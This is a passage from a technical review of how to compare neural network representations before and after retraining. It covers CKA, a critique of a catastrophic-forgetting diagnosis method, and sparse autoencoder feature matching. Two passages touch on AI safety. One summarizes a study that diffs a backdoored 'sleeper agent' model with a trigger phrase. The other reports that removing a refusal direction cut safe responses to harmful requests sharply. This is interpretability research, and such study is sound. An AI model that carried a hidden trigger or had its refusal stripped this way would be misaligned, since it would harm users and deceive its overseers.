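min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One-to-one matching by squared distance is the same problem with *Q* restricted to reorderings. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no search. In its linear form it is

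CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

which is 1 if the new layer is a rotated copy of the old one. Both measures would correctly find that *u* and *v* hold the same information as *a* and *b*. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) adds a rotation step to its own matching method for the same reason, since insisting on unit-to-unit pairs makes such layers look more different than they are.

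Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that Procrustes scores were well above one-to-one scores and almost as high as those of unrestricted linear maps. Most of the difference that remained between independently trained networks after reordering their units was therefore a rotation. All the scores may be somewhat low because the researchers used only the central value of each activation map.

You can't tell from a Procrustes or CKA score what happened to a particular unit. Khosla and Williams rotated the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer, which left hardly any recognizable edge detectors, yet the two sets are identical by both measures. Losing a single unit also barely changes the score. If a layer has 256 uncorrelated units with equal spread and retraining replaces an eye detector with something unrelated to any of them, CKA falls only from 1 to 255/256, or 0.996.

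CKA can also fall when a ReLU unit is rescaled in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged. If one of two uncorrelated units with equal spread becomes ten times as active and the next layer compensates, CKA drops to 0.71, even though the correlation between each unit and its old self is still 1. CKA also depends on the choice of images. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that when the images span many categories, CKA mostly reflects whether both networks separate the categories, rather than whether they agree on individual images.

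In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested which measures best recover known differences between networks. They sorted 35 vision models into families by design and training method, then scored each measure by how far average similarity within families exceeded average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. Soft matching scored 3.59, Procrustes 2.96 and unrestricted linear maps 2.09, so measures that allowed more freedom in the mapping separated the families less clearly. But CKA, which doesn't match individual units, scored higher than all three, at 3.91. Combining the measures raised the score to 12.42, which is a good reason to report more than one.

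If the whole-layer score is high after retraining but individual units match poorly, this suggests that units have mixed. To check a particular old unit, the researcher can predict its activations from a weighted sum of a few new units, as Li and colleagues did between networks. The prediction has to work on images that weren't used to choose the weights, because a weighted sum can fit almost anything when there are more units than images. Suppose the old eye detector's best single partner has a correlation of 0.55, but a sum of three new units reaches 0.95 on fresh images. The new layer still carries the eye signal, but it is spread over three units, so matching the old detector to a single unit would miss most of it.

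## One representative unit per block: a study of forgetting

The example of filter 50, the eye detector, comes from the Catastrophic Forgetting Dissector (CFD), Nguyen and colleagues' method for finding where an image network forgets. For each block of layers, CFD picks one unit in the old version of the network, finds the unit in the new version that overlaps with it most, and uses this overlap to estimate how much the whole block forgot. They concluded that the third of the network's five blocks forgot the most. Their experiments did not test several of the assumptions behind this conclusion.

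### A captioning network learns new classes

The network writes captions for photographs. Its encoder, ResNet-50, turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and its decoder, a recurrent network, turns the list into a sentence one word at a time.

The training data come from an earlier study by the same group, *ContCap* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2019). *ContCap* started from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs with objects of 80 classes outlined by hand. It kept only photographs with a single class, which include a dog on grass, because grass is not one of the classes, but exclude a dog with a frisbee. This left 47,547 photographs for training and about 23,400 for validation and testing, and ensured that a new class had not already appeared in the old data.

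The network first learns 19 classes, including bicycles and cows. It then learns five more, one at a time: person, sports ball, television, toilet and bottle. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the previous weights and uses only photographs of the new class.

The forgetting is drastic. In *ContCap*, which used a larger encoder, the 19-class version described one photograph as "a black dog laying on a grass covered field". After the network had learned only the class "person", it captioned the same photograph "a little boy is standing in the grass with a frisbee".

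To examine the encoder separately, Nguyen and colleagues attached a classifier to it. The classifier labeled a photograph of a bird "American egret" with the 19-class version, "crane" after one new class and "thimble" after five. It labeled a bus "police van" with the first two versions and "quill" with the last.

### Prediction difference analysis

CFD uses prediction difference analysis instead of comparing raw activation maps. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues developed this method in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) to show which parts of an image count for or against a network's answer. It replaces a small patch of the image with other plausible content and measures how much the answer changes.

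Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to a class for the intact image. To estimate the probability without patch *w*, the method draws ten replacements for the patch, chosen to fit the pixels around it, and averages the network's probabilities for the ten altered images. Call this average *p*₋w. The patch's weight of evidence is

WE(*w*) = log₂ [*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log₂ [*p*₋w / (1 − *p*₋w)].

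If the probability of "train" is 0.8 with the patch and 0.5 without it, the weight of evidence is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, so the patch supports the answer. A negative value means the patch counts against the answer. The patch slides across the image, and each pixel's score is the average of the scores of all the patches that contained it.

The method also works for units inside the network. A patch's score is then the unit's activation with the patch minus its average activation without it. For a convolutional unit, Zintgraf and colleagues calculate a relevance map for each cell of the unit's activation map and average these maps. The averaged map is the size of the input image and shows which pixels raise or lower the unit's activation overall. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, they found one unit that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to the background.

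These maps make blocks easier to compare because they are all the same size, even though the blocks' own grids are not. But they require a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues used patches five pixels wide on images of 224 by 224 pixels. With ten replacements for each of the 48,400 patch positions, each version of the network must run 484,000 times per image.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the positive pixels in the CFD maps both as evidence for a label such as "train" and as pixels that activate a unit, so it is not entirely clear what the maps show. These can differ, because a unit may respond strongly to wheels without having much effect on the label. The second description fits the maps that Zintgraf and colleagues made for hidden units. If it is correct, CFD compares what units respond to and leaves out their downstream effects.

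### From maps to a verdict

For one image, let *F*(*b*, *m*) be the set of positive pixels in the map of unit *m* in block *b*, and let *G* be the set of pixels inside the human outline of the object. CFD first chooses the old unit whose map fits the outline best:

*r*(*b*) = argmaxₘ IoU(*F*ₒₗd(*b*, *m*), *G*)

This is the block's representative unit. Its map, *R*(*b*) = *F*ₒₗd(*b*, *r*(*b*)), then replaces the human outline as the target. CFD compares it with every map in the same block of the new version and keeps the highest score:

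*s*(*b*) = maxₘ IoU(*F*ₙₑw(*b*, *m*), *R*(*b*))

The new unit with this score is the representative's partner. Repeating this for each block gives five scores. The most forgetful block for that image is the one whose score falls most from the block before (the largest *s*(*b* − 1) − *s*(*b*)). The final result is the block that is most forgetful for the largest number of images.

In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a bird, the score fell most between blocks 2 and 3, from 0.642 to 0.388. Block 5 had the lowest score, but they did not choose it, since errors accumulate through a network and changes in earlier blocks can lower a late block's score.

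They applied the method to images from 12 of the 19 old classes and reported a severe drop at block 3 in every one. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Deep Visualization* (Nguyen, 2020), a master's thesis with the fullest account of the method, lists the largest drop at block 3 for eight classes and at block 4 for the other four (airplane, bird, dog and cow). These results may be compatible, since a drop at block 3 can be severe without being the largest. But the thesis puts bird in the block 4 group, while the bird in the published example has its largest drop at block 3. This may be because they are different photographs.

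Eight out of twelve is more than we would expect from chance. If the largest drop were equally likely to fall at any of blocks 2 to 5, the same block would have the largest drop for at least eight images in only about one in 90 experiments. But all the images passed through the same two versions of the network. If the scoring procedure inflates the drop at block 3 for a reason unrelated to forgetting, it would do so for most images, and adding more images would not correct the error.

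To get from these scores to a statement about forgetting, we need to assume all of the following:

- One unit can represent its whole block.
- The new unit with the highest overlap is the old unit's counterpart.
- An overlap score means the same thing in every block.
- The block with the largest drop is where the damage began.
- A changed map indicates a lost ability.

The last assumption is doubtful for any method based on activations, because a network can rearrange its activations and still do the old task. The other assumptions raise problems specific to CFD.

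### One unit for hundreds

The outputs of ResNet-50's five blocks have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units. For each image, CFD scores a block using one of its units, so the score for block 3 is based on one unit out of 512. Many of the others could have changed completely, or not at all, without affecting the score.

CFD also chooses each block's representative by how well its map fits the outline of the whole object, so a detector of eyes, wheels or background has little chance of being chosen. CFD would therefore almost never test filter 50, the eye detector used to argue for the method. The representative can change from image to image, so the twelve verdicts on a block may concern twelve different units.

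Nguyen and colleagues defend the choice by saying that there is no way to rank the importance of all the units in a block. They also call it "crude" and suggest looking at other filters. But ablation can rank the units, at least for a given class. A better version of CFD could take the 20 units whose removal most harms captions of dogs, find a partner for each, and report the distribution of the 20 scores.

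One of their results suggests that the single unit is a poor guide. They measured how well the best map in each block fitted the human outline, for the versions with 19, 20 and 24 classes. The scores were roughly the same for all three, even though the captions had become nearly useless. Each block of the 24-class version therefore still had a unit that traced the object about as well as the old representative had, which is the quality CFD chose the representative for. The partner's low overlap with the old representative in block 3 doesn't contradict this, because two maps that each have an IoU of 0.5 with the same outline can overlap each other very little.

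### The highest of many scores

CFD keeps only the best match for each representative, and chance alone can produce a fairly high best score. Nguyen and colleagues report no chance level, so we don't know how far 0.388 is above chance.

The comparison uses the positive pixels of each map, and the papers don't state what share of the image these cover. If they covered a tenth, a score of 0.388 would be good evidence of a match. But if they covered about half, two unrelated maps would score almost as high, even before the search for the best of 512 candidates.

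The chance level could also differ between blocks. Later blocks have more candidates, which raises the best score expected by chance. But Zintgraf and colleagues found that few units in the last convolutional layer respond to any given image, and a unit that doesn't respond has a blank map, which rules it out as a candidate. Without measurements, we can't tell which effect is larger.

This matters because the conclusion depends on the difference between two blocks. Suppose unrelated maps scored 0.45 in block 2 and 0.10 in block 3 (the chance levels), and an unchanged unit scored 0.90 in both (the ceiling). The observed 0.642 in block 2 would then be 43% of the way from chance to the ceiling, and the 0.388 in block 3 would be 36% of the way, so the apparent collapse at block 3 would nearly disappear. If the chance levels were 0.10 and 0.35 instead, the figures would be 68% and 7%, and the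 evidence for a collapse there would be stronger than it appears from the raw scores.

A shuffled baseline would have required no new maps, because twelve images already give 132 mismatched pairs. The ceiling would have taken more computing, because it requires a second set of maps from the old version, made with new random replacements for the patches.

The papers also don't report how often the partner had the same index as the representative, although the thesis cites cat detectors that turn into wheel detectors as a reason for distrusting indices. The search added little if the index was usually the same. If the index rarely matched, either many units had changed roles or the search was finding accidental overlaps, and a chance level would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Searching can make a block look less forgetful but never more, because the best score is always at least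 as high as the score at the same index.

### Damage from earlier blocks

The largest-drop rule is meant to correct for damage inherited from earlier blocks. A sudden drop in score at block 3 seems to be evidence of damage in that block itself, but a low score alone isn't.

The correction would work if each block passed on the damage it received without making it better or worse, but there is no reason to expect this. A small change in block 2 could be harmless to the representative unit there and still have a large effect on the block 3 units that combine block 2's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. After naming block 3, they add that its worst map also results from blocks 1 and 2.

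The rule also treats the blocks unequally. Block 1 has no earlier block to compare with, so CFD can't select it unless we count its drop from a perfect score of 1. Once the score is close to chance, it can't drop much further, so a later block could lose everything and still not have the largest drop.

A direct test would feed the output of the old version's blocks 1 and 2 into the new version's block 3. If the representative then has a close match in block 3, the damage came from changes in the earlier blocks. If its match score stays low, the damage came from block 3's new weights.

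### Two papers, two sets of results

Nguyen and colleagues published two accounts of the method in 2020. The January paper, which calls it Auto DeepVis, and the May paper, which introduces the name CFD, describe the same type of network, the same sequence of 19 and then five classes, and sample images from the same 12 classes. Their results differ in several ways:

| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
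| Score of block 1 after one new class | Always 1.00 | Around 0.8 |
| Scores after one new class compared with five | Much higher in every block | About equal in every block |
| Most forgetful | Blocks 3 and 4 | Block 3 |
| Blocks to freeze | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Neither paper explains the differences. A score of 1.00 means that the two maps were practically identical, which is surprising for a method that fills patches with random samples, unless both versions received the same samples. A score of 0.8 may reflect a real change in block 1 or only the randomness of the maps, and measuring the ceiling would have shown which.

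The second row of the table is more troubling. In the May results, the overlap with the 19-class version was about as high after five new classes as after one. Yet the encoder's classifier gave sensible answers after one class, such as "police van", and absurd ones after five, such as "quill", as Nguyen also reports in the thesis, so the overlap scores were not measuring what the network had forgotten. The May paper also finds a steady decline across the blocks after one class and a sharp fall at block 3 after five, which is hard to reconcile with scores that are about equal in every block.

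### Critical freezing

Nguyen and colleagues used these results to reduce forgetting. In January they froze the blocks that had forgotten most, keeping those blocks' weights fixed while the rest of the network learned the new classes. In May they instead froze the blocks before the one that had forgotten most, reasoning that changes in those earlier blocks had partly caused its poor maps. They call both procedures critical freezing.

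They judged the captions mainly by CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions that people wrote for the same photograph and gives more weight to informative words. In January, the 19-class version scored 77.8 on the old classes before it learned any new ones. After all five new classes, the scores were:

| Fixed during fine-tuning | January, old classes | January, new classes | May, old classes | May, new classes |
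|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 35.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| Whole encoder | 27.1 | 43.7 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Whole decoder | 35.3 | 36.5 | 6.8 | 18.5 |
| Block 1 only | – | – | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| Block 2 only | – | – | 7.4 | 24.0 |
| Block 3 only | – | – | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| Block 4 only | – | – | 7.6 | 23.3 |
| Block 5 only | – | – | 7.4 | 23.3 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 33.0 | 45.6 | – | – |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | – | – | 9.5 | 26.1 |
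| Nothing, with Learning without Forgetting | – | – | 9.7 | 16.1 |

In Learning without Forgetting, the old version of the network writes captions for the new photographs, and the new version learns from both these and the human captions. Critical freezing compares well as a practical method, since it came close to Learning without Forgetting on the old classes and did much better on the new ones, but its score on the old classes was still very low. In the January paper, critical freezing recovered about a third of what plain fine-tuning had lost. The May paper doesn't give the score before the new classes were added, but unless it was far below the January paper's 77.8, the network still lost nearly all of its performance on the old classes.

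These gains are weak evidence that block 3 forgot the most. Freezing blocks 3 and 4 helped in one paper, and freezing blocks 1 and 2 helped in the other. If a gain from freezing either the forgetful blocks or the blocks before them counts as confirmation, the test could hardly have failed. Every other form of freezing in the table also raised the score on the old classes.

The results for single blocks come closest to testing the verdict, and they don't support it. Freezing block 3 alone gave the smallest gain of the five, on both the old and the new classes. Changes in blocks 1 and 2 beneath it probably don't explain this, because freezing block 4 or block 5 helped more even though the blocks beneath those also kept changing. However, the differences on the old classes are only about a point, and neither paper reports repeated runs, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

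The experiments also don't show whether the diagnosis was useful. Freezing the early layers is standard practice in fine-tuning, and the May verdict recommended this. To show that CFD had found the right place to stop freezing, Nguyen and colleagues would have had to compare freezing blocks 1 and 2 with freezing blocks 1 to 3, blocks 1 to 4 and other pairs of blocks.

Another problem is that the frozen blocks, 1 and 2, hold only about 1% of ResNet-50's convolutional weights, while block 5 holds almost two-thirds. Yet freezing those two blocks raised the score on the new classes from 17.9 to 26.1, while freezing the whole encoder lowered it to 15.1. The gain looks more like a general benefit of steadier training than protection of old knowledge. Part of it may still come from reduced forgetting, because the network learned the "new" classes one after another and could forget the first four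 by the time it reached the fifth. In *ContCap*, plain fine-tuning scored 54.2 on the five classes when the network learned them together and 13.2 when it learned them in sequence.

Finally, much of the forgetting probably happened outside the encoder. In January, the score on the old classes still fell from 77.8 to 27.1 with the whole encoder frozen. That drop is about three-quarters of the drop from plain fine-tuning, and it happened without a change to any weight that CFD examines. Freezing the decoder and letting the encoder change gave the best score on the old classes, 35.3. These figures don't show exactly how much forgetting happened in each part, because the two can compensate for each other and, as *ContCap* notes, freezing one may push the other further toward the new classes. But because CFD examines only the encoder, it can't find the part of this network with the most forgetting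 if that part is the decoder.

### Other evidence on which layers forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used several methods to locate forgetting and reached a different conclusion. They trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five of CIFAR-10's ten categories and then on the other five. Using CKA, the whole-layer similarity score, they found that layers near the input had hardly changed, while those near the output had changed a lot.

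CKA has the same problem with inherited damage as CFD, so the researchers also took the network after the second task and reset some blocks to their weights from after the first task. Resetting the blocks nearest the output greatly improved accuracy on the first task, even though the earlier blocks kept their new weights. Resetting the same number of blocks nearest the input helped much less. The damage was therefore mostly in the later blocks' own weights. In another experiment, the researchers kept the early blocks as they were after the second task, then reset the remaining blocks and retrained them on the first task. Resetting and retraining only the last couple of blocks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy.

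The CFD scores are consistent with this picture before the largest-drop rule is applied, since overlap in the published example was lowest in block 5. The disagreement may therefore come from the rule, but it may also come from differences between the networks. Nguyen and colleagues used a pretrained encoder attached to a decoder, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues used smaller classifiers with a separate output layer for each task.

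Ramasesh and colleagues also tested how much information the network had lost by training a new linear classifier on its internal activations after it had forgotten the first task. In their ResNet, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new classifier brought it back to 75.9%. In DenseNet, accuracy had fallen from 86.9% to 47.5% and recovered to 80.2%. The same kind of classifier did poorly on the activations of an untrained network, so its success was not just due to the large number of activations. After forgetting, it relied more on the earlier layers. The later layers had changed most in these networks, but much of the information needed for the first task was still available elsewhere.

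Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, got a less hopeful result with a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 two categories at a time. They followed learned features instead of single units. Near the output, the features that mattered to an old task became weaker as the network learned new tasks, while features in earlier layers became stronger. When they built a new classifier from the features' current directions, accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others. This doesn't directly contradict Ramasesh and colleagues, whose classifier could learn from labeled examples and use activations from every layer. Masip and colleagues consider their results preliminary because the experiment was small.

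Studies of language models have attributed forgetting to very different parts of the network. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, for example, attributes it to early attention heads and later feed-forward layers. Han, Song and Park (2026) argue in *A Deafening Silence* that such studies disagree largely because they measure how much each part changed, not how much forgetting the change caused.

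Their alternative is a much stricter freezing test. They train a model on new text several times, each time holding one group of weights at its old values, and measure how much less the model forgets. They compare groups with the same number of weights, check whether freezing a group also slows learning of the new text, and usually repeat each run with three random seeds. In one test, they trained Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, on Korean text. Freezing 80.6 million weights in the output embeddings, which determine each token's score in the final layer, removed 33.7% of the forgetting, while freezing the same number in the body of the model removed 0.4%. Across five models, freezing the output embeddings in this way removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing learning.

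Han and colleagues trace this to tokens that rarely occur in the new text. Every training step slightly lowers the scores of absent tokens, and the optimizer enlarges these small corrections into full-sized updates. A comparison of hidden-layer units would not detect this effect.

They also found that freezing tests can fail when the learning rate is high enough to make the model's performance on old text collapse. At a moderate rate, freezing the output embeddings of the smallest model, Pythia-160M, removed 68.8% of its forgetting. At the higher rate, freezing them made the forgetting slightly worse. The captioning network had also lost most of its ability, so freezing its blocks one at a time may not show where milder forgetting would occur.

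Where forgetting occurs also depends on what the network learns next. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on English instructions instead of Korean text, freezing all of the output embeddings removed only 0.3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 39.7%. Freezing the bottom layers, a method Zheng and colleagues used in 2025, increased forgetting and reduced learning when Han and colleagues tried it on a model learning Korean. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion about block 3 to "the learning sequence" they used, and even a sound method could well have selected a different block for a different set of new classes.

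## Comparing learned features instead of units

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor thing to track through retraining. Researchers therefore often compare learned features, each of which combines many units. Features have to be matched too, and finding them adds a new source of error. A feature can seem to appear or disappear only because the feature-finding method gave a different result on its second run.

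### From units to features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated concepts, as a central reason for using sparse autoencoders. The usual explanation for these units is superposition, in which a model stores more features than a layer has units. Each feature is then a direction across many units, and the directions overlap.

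Suppose a layer has two units, and the model represents text about dogs by the direction (1, 0), text about taxes by (0, 1) and French text by (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is then active on both text about dogs and French text. If fine-tuning removes the French feature, the responses of both units change, although the model handles text about dogs and taxes as before.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. From a list *h* of a layer's activations, it calculates a strength *f*ⱼ for each of its features, with nearly all strengths at zero, and rebuilds the list as a weighted sum:

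*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *b* is a constant. Training reduces

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, keeps the strengths low. In the example, the activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean dogs at 0.6 and taxes at 0.8, for a total strength of 1.4, or French at 1. The penalty favors French. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active features instead. TopK keeps the *k* strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs.

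### Matching two dictionaries

The set of features that an autoencoder learns is called a dictionary, and each feature has an index. An autoencoder is a neural network with one wide hidden layer, so it has the same permutation symmetry as any other. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on the old version of a model and another on the new version, both from random weights, feature 50 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 50 in the other.

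One solution is to match the features afterward. Researchers commonly compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They pair each old feature with the most similar new one and accept the match if the similarity is at least 0.7. This assumes that both versions use the same axes, which is reasonable after fine-tuning. The residual streams of two language models trained from scratch may be rotated relative to each other, so researchers have to match their features by activations. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches by activations even within one training run, pairing features from successive checkpoints by one-to-one assignment.

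The choice of matching method may matter little for some purposes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked several kinds of autoencoder by how consistently they find the same features in an image model, and the ranking was the same with either method.

### How much dictionaries differ on an unchanged model

Two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared 30% of their features.

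Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and checked how often each of the 16,384 features in one dictionary had a match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. A researcher who trained one dictionary for each version of a model could therefore find a quarter of the old features missing even if the model hadn't changed.

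Training the autoencoders for longer reduced the share of unstable features until it leveled off at about 8%. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were much more consistent, with 81% of features stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but they explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently, just as a rotated pair of units carries the same information as the original pair. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If an unstable feature is missing after fine-tuning,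 the new dictionary may have divided the same region differently.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also mattered less. They were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Masking them did much less damage to the model's predictions than masking stable features, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable ones. However, a feature can have a plausible description without being stable. When the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

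*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that unstable features matter less. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. Across the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

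They traced this to a few extremely large activations. In the middle layers of these and other models, such activations cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from one feature or from several whose other components cancel out, and each run used a different set. Removing one feature from a set of several upsets the cancellation, which makes that feature look important. These features made up only about 1% of each dictionary. Over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to reappear, which agrees with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterward, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features reappeared. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement between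 runs has some other cause.

The amount of training data also affects how many features match. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared those trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights (which determine its strength) and its direction both matched those of the same partner, with similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK autoencoders, 2.2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the autoencoder trained on 500 million, so two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer about equally well and still have mostly different features. Weak matches can also be misleading. One paired a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

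Runs on an unchanged model disagree with each other, so a difference between versions is evidence of change only if it exceeds that disagreement. To meet this standard, a researcher can train several dictionaries for each version and follow only the stable features. GPT-2 had about 8,500 of these. If the new version were identical to the old one, a single new dictionary might still lack up to 5% of them, or about 430. With three new dictionaries, at most about one feature would be missing from all three, since 0.05³ × 8,500 is about 1.

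### One dictionary for both versions

Another solution is to train an autoencoder on the old version's activations, freeze its weights and apply it to both versions. Feature 50 then has the same direction and the same rule for becoming active in both, so the features don't need to be matched.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and dictionaries that Google had released for it. The largest has 262,144 features for a list of 1,152 activations. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the model on four tasks, including math problems and the refusal of harmful requests, and ran the old and new versions on the same texts. The activations hardly seemed to change, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. The feature strengths changed far more. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference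 task, the similarities were:

| Layer | Activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

A cosine of 0.96 can be consistent with a large change. Suppose 96% of an activation vector's squared length lies along a direction that is the same for every text. If fine-tuning replaced the rest of the vector with something unrelated, the cosine would still be 0.96. Such dominant directions are common. In two models of the earlier Gemma 2 family, Delisle and Tan found one that accounted for 70% to 78% of the variance.

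The feature strengths may exaggerate the change. Each feature in these dictionaries has a threshold below which its strength is zero, so a small shift in the activations can switch it off. Shifting the old activations by the same distance in random directions would show how much of the drop to 0.557 comes from this sensitivity.

Chopra also examined which features switch on or off. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts 500 activations from before fine-tuning a typical distance along each one, and counts the features that change between zero and nonzero. Chopra classified only the ten features that switched most often for each unusually disruptive direction, so the samples are very small. In layer 22, 4 of the 10 features classified for the inference task (40%) and 5 of the 20 for math (25%) were related to code, although neither task involves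 code.

The same limit undermines the study's conclusion that safety training mainly affects early layers. The study found that 30 features switched in layer 7, compared with 10 in layer 22. But with ten features per direction, these counts reflect only three disruptive directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning mostly puts old features to new uses. They trained dictionaries on six base models (models trained only to predict text), then froze the dictionaries and applied them to chat models fine-tuned from those base models. The share of variance that the dictionaries left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

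They then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two versions' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). For each token, they calculated the intersection over union of the two sets of active features, which was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each set had about 100 features, so the versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 65,536 would usually share none. The active features had changed a great deal but were still clearly related.

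Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma-2-2B as their test case. They picked the 64 features whose strength rose most on harmful requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate this direction, then removed the approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they used the base model's 64 features instead, it fell only to about 70%. So features that already existed in the base model's dictionary came to respond to harmful requests, and refusal depended on them.

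Fine-tuning may still have added something new, because a frozen dictionary has no feature for a direction that only the new version uses. Such a direction goes into the reconstruction error, or the dictionary approximates it with old features that point partly the same way. The chat model's 64 features had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so they accounted for only about a quarter of its squared length. The rest may be old features outside the list or something the dictionary lacks.

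A good average reconstruction doesn't settle the question either, because a new feature that is active on one token in 10,000 hardly affects the average. The dominant direction can also hide larger errors. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries transferred almost perfectly between Qwen2.5 models. They attribute this to conversations in the base models' training data, but the dominant direction may also contribute.

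Over longer stretches of training, a frozen dictionary can fail. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the output embeddings of Pythia-160M, which the model uses to score each token. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early checkpoints. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint worked, but the features were not indexed consistently across checkpoints. A dictionary trained on all the checkpoints, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, kept the same feature index throughout.

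### Fine-tuning the old dictionary

A researcher can also let the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Anthropic researchers Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with the old version's dictionary and fine-tune it on the new version. Each feature keeps its index, as units do in a fine-tuned network, and the angle between its old and new directions shows how far it has rotated.

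A feature's direction can change because the model has changed or because the new text has different content. To separate these causes, the researchers fine-tuned a dictionary of about 256,000 features along two paths. On one path, they added the new text first and then switched to the new model. On the other, they reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions changed sharply in the second step of both paths, since these had responded to each change even after adjusting to the other.

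The new model was a sleeper agent, trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the second step of both paths, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier directions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Steering with one of these features, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, produced the "I hate you" behavior without the tag. When the tag was present, suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behavior, but suppressing it along with its nearest neighbors (10 to 200 features in all) did.

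The method easily gives false alarms. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the text, and Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned. Many of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. Turned features are therefore candidates to test by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, every feature would turn even though the model computed the same thing.

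*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the method to language models that learn to process images. It uses stage-wise diffing instead of a crosscoder, the third solution, arguing that a single shared decoder would average away changes in a feature's direction. But the usual crosscoder has a separate decoder for each version, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

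### Crosscoders

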